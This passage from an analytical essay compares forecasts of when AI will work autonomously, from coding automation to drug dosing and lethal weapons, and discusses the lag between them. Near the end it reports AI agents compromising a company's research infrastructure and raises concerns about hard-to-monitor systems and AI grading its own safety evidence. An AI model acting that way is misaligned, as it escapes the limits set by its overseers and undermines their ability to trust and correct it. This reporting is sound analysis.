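| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Median mid-2028 | First real use |
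| Eli Lifland, early 2026 | The same | Median mid-2030 | First real use |
| Brendan Halstead, summer 2026 | The same | 60% by January 2030 | First real use |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | First real use |
| **General ability** | | | |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 or early 2028 | First demonstration |
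| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | First demonstration |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | First demonstration |
| **High-stakes work** | | | |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2016 | Machines do surgery better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2053 | First demonstration |
| UBS, 2017 | Remotely controlled planes carry passengers | About 2025 | First real use |
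| Elon Musk, April 2025 | Robots surpass the best human surgeons | About 2030 | First demonstration |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | A G-20 country fields a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop | Median May 2031 | First real use |
| David Petraeus, October 2026 | AI begins to command groups of autonomous machines | 2030 | First real use |

None of these forecasts gives a date for the licensed, routine use of a high-stakes agent, so one end of the lag is missing.

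### Karpathy's decade and OpenAI's intern

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" as employees and that fixing them would take about a decade. He said that, among other things, they could not use a computer properly or remember what someone had told them. "It just feels like a decade to me", he said, an intuition he based on some 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI.

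Some employers were having similar doubts. *As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI* (Coacci, 2025) cited a finding by the research firm Gartner that half of the organisations planning large cuts to customer-service staff by 2027 were abandoning those plans. An AI agent at the consultancy McKinsey had cut the time to review project proposals from 20 days to two, but a person still had to check its work.

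Eleven months after Karpathy's interview, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

"They just don't work" therefore no longer describes supervised agents, and a decade looks too long for them. Karpathy's forecast is harder to judge for agents that work alone. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, a success rate few companies would accept from an employee.

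OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, so the company could reach its goal without granting full autonomy. OpenAI also defines success and measures it. By its own account, it met its previous target on time, which is mild evidence that it will meet this one, but choosing what to study may be a bigger step than carrying out a defined task. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output.

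### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explains its method in the most detail. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's summer update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

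The group's favourite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If uplift is *u*, the simple version of the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. With a doubling time *D*, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*u*_target − 1)/(*u*_now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's best guesses are that the uplift, *u*, is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. *u* − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from summer 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

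The present uplift is hard to measure, and it moves the date a good deal:

| Present uplift | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff's own estimates, April 2026 | Summer 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | Spring 2030 |

METR's figures are probably too low. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part in its study or withheld work they expected AI to speed up. Staff at an AI company may give figures that are too high.

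The group also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this agreement somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views".

They also adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. Lifland had similarly moved the date from the group's previous model, for a slightly stronger milestone, from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

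### Hassabis, Legg and Amodei

The leaders of AI companies give less explanation for their dates. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, and he describes himself as "updating nearer and nearer."

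Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, expects AGI sooner. His latest estimate is a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He has predicted AGI by about 2028 since at least 2011, originally because of the growth in computing power.

Much of the gap between the two men comes from their definitions. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human abilities. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. An AI could meet Legg's standard years before it passed that test.

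Neither standard settles whether an AI could work alone in a hospital. A model that derived general relativity might still misread one prescription in 10,000, and an insulin pump doses patients every five minutes without understanding physics. Amodei's phrase, "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", is closer to what hospital work requires, but the tasks it excludes could be those where a rare mistake kills someone.

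### Weapons, surgery and flight

On Metaculus, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site combines the results. The middle half of the combined forecast for lethal weapons ran from April 2029 to July 2037, with a 7.4% chance of a date after January 2050. Only 17 people had contributed, so one or two more could shift those figures noticeably.

The question's wording is a bigger problem, because the United States is in the G-20 and has had the automatic Phalanx gun since 1980. A forecaster who answered 2031 must have had a more capable or less supervised weapon in mind. Russia is also in the G-20, and if Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, something close to the forecast event may have happened almost five years before the median date.

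In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the country would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031. A related question gave an 80% chance that "slaughterbots", small drones that hunt people, will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. That forecast has little bearing on when a government will trust such a machine, because a terrorist doesn't need a licence or a low error rate to use one.

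Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said on an investor's podcast that by 2030 there will be "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems", along with AI agents that work as staff officers. In the network he has in mind, according to TechSpot, sensors send data to a central command system that directs weapons with little or no human involvement. This would be much closer to an independent lethal agent than a Phalanx is, because the software would help to run a whole operation.

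But "the beginning" could mean a trial with three drones, and "little or no" could describe either a supervised or an unsupervised system. Petraeus based the date on judgement. He also thinks the United States has yet to make some of the institutional changes that autonomous warfare would need, so the software could be ready before the army is ready to use it.

Musk wrote in April 2025 that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five. He did not predict when a hospital would let a robot operate with no surgeon in the room. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated in 2017 that remotely controlled planes could carry passengers by about 2025, but no airline flies one yet. In a survey published with the estimate, 54% of respondents said they would be unlikely to board a pilotless plane. Forecasts that give a date for AI starting new prescriptions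 are even rarer.

### What lag do the dates imply?

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming retail workers by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, a lag of 22 years. But they expected machines to outperform truck drivers, whose mistakes can easily kill, by 2027, four years before retail workers. Their forecasts therefore don't consistently place high-stakes work later.

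Difficulty explains this better than danger does. A truck on a motorway has to follow a lane and keep its distance, while a surgeon has to handle soft tissue that differs between patients. Respondents were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 22 years leave out licensing, liability and public trust.

These forecasts are also old. The respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022. When Grace's team repeated its survey in 2023, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than it had been the year before.

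The AI Futures Project comes closest to modelling a lag between lower-consequence and high-stakes work. After the Automated Coder, it forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would include choosing drug doses. Halstead adjusts the time between these two milestones by hand. In a quarter of his simulations, he makes it at least six months because some research steps cannot run in parallel. He also sets a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal chances, because AI may speed up the design of its own hardware. However, these forecasts cover when AI gains each ability, and a hospital could take years to start using the more capable AI.

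Pairing forecasts from different sources can put autonomous AI in high-stakes work either before or after its arrival in lower-consequence work. The Metaculus date for weapons is three years after Kokotajlo's date for coders, one year after Lifland's, and more than four years before Karpathy's date for useful agents. These differences come mainly from who made the forecast and what they counted as success.

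### Undefined autonomy and missing error rates

The RAND Forecasting Initiative avoids one of these problems. It asks whether the US military will acknowledge, within the next four quarters, using an autonomous drone to identify and attack a human target. It follows the Red Cross definition of autonomous, which requires the drone to select and attack targets without human intervention, and the drone must have been in that mode at the time. A Kargu-2 under manual control would not count.

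However, a "yes" also requires an official statement. If a drone killed someone autonomously and the Pentagon kept quiet, the answer would be "no", so forecasts partly depend on how open forecasters expect the Pentagon to be.

A narrow event can also fail to happen while the technology behind it spreads. An earlier Metaculus question on whether anyone would carry out an autonomous assassination by 2025 resolved "no". Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, calls this "a close one" because drones that hunt soldiers were by then regularly used in the war in Ukraine. It calls these drones "slaughterbots", but this is a loose use of the term because people still chose the targets for most of them.

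No forecast in the table specifies an error rate. Grace's survey comes closest because it required machines to do the job better than people, but "better" could mean fewer deaths or faster operations. A more useful forecast would have an outcome everyone could agree on, such as whether the FDA will license an AI system by 2032 to choose first doses of heart drugs without a pharmacist's check, on evidence of fewer than one fatal error in a million doses.

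The AI Futures Project's dates are for when AI will be able to do the work, not when it will be allowed to. The project now states that these dates assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. Some of its forecasters had previously assumed this without saying so. The model does not forecast managers' decisions, so its mid-2028 date is not a prediction of when companies will dismiss their programmers.

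Many of the forecasters also have money or a reputation at stake. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic raise money partly on the promise of rapid progress. Musk's company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, and his 2019 forecast for robotaxis was badly wrong. Petraeus joined the investment firm KKR in 2013. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have no model to sell, but they are known for predicting fast progress, and they grade their own predictions. They estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. Metaculus rewards accuracy, but its weapons question may not resolve until 2050, so forecasters have only a weak incentive to keep their answers up to date.

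These interests are a reason to prefer forecasts that include their calculations, though they do not make the dates wrong. Anyone can change Kokotajlo's uplift figure and see how the forecast changes, which isn't possible with a feeling about the next two or three years.

### Would very capable AI shorten the lag?

The argument for a short lag between autonomy in lower-consequence work and autonomy in high-stakes work is that an AI able to do research could also do the engineering that makes other AI systems safe. OpenAI writes, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Kanchwala quotes a broader version from Hassabis: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else."

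For drug dosing, the argument would be roughly that thousands of AI researchers could search hospital records for unusual patients, build simulated cases from them, find the dosing agent's mistakes and retrain it overnight. They could also write a small conventional program for the most common drugs, so that the neural network would handle fewer doses. Engineers could check that program line by line.

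By the simpler of the two reliability curves, an agent good enough for dosing would arrive six years after one good enough for refunds if progress continued at the recent pace. But if the refund agent is ready now, and research continues at today's pace until spring 2028 and then runs ten times as fast, the remaining 4.7 years of work would take less than six months. The dosing agent would then be ready in under two years.

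Testing on patients would not speed up in the same way, though a hundred large hospitals could still finish it in a month. Very capable AI could therefore remove most of the technical lag where the limit is one fatal error in a million. The limit for airliners is too strict to test in flight, so AI engineers would have to satisfy regulators with proofs and documents instead.

The lag could be long if safety work falls behind. In the same statement, OpenAI warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Halstead suspects that even the Automated Coder could end up "alignment bottlenecked", with enough technical skill but too little honesty or judgement for people to rely on it.

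OpenAI's actions in summer 2026 give some support to this view, since the company gave a more capable model less freedom. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with heavy restrictions. On 7 August, it added further limits after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%.

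The research continued despite the restrictions, and other models used about 85% of the computing power that Astra lost. A hospital could similarly keep using a weaker, better-understood agent while a stronger one waited for approval, so better models would not necessarily mean longer delays for every job.

An accident could lengthen the lag more suddenly. One serious crash was enough to end Cruise's robotaxi service, although its rival Waymo kept operating. According to a report that Kanchwala cites, Hassabis warned in October 2026 that AI was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. His date for AGI falls in the same period.

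The two sides also disagree about how far to trust safety evidence that an AI produced. If an automated researcher designs the dosing agent, writes its tests and marks the answers, a misconception about kidney patients could pass through all three stages. Even separate language models often make the same mistake. A regulator who worries about this will want results from real patients or from a team that did not use the same model, and AI saves much less time in getting those results.
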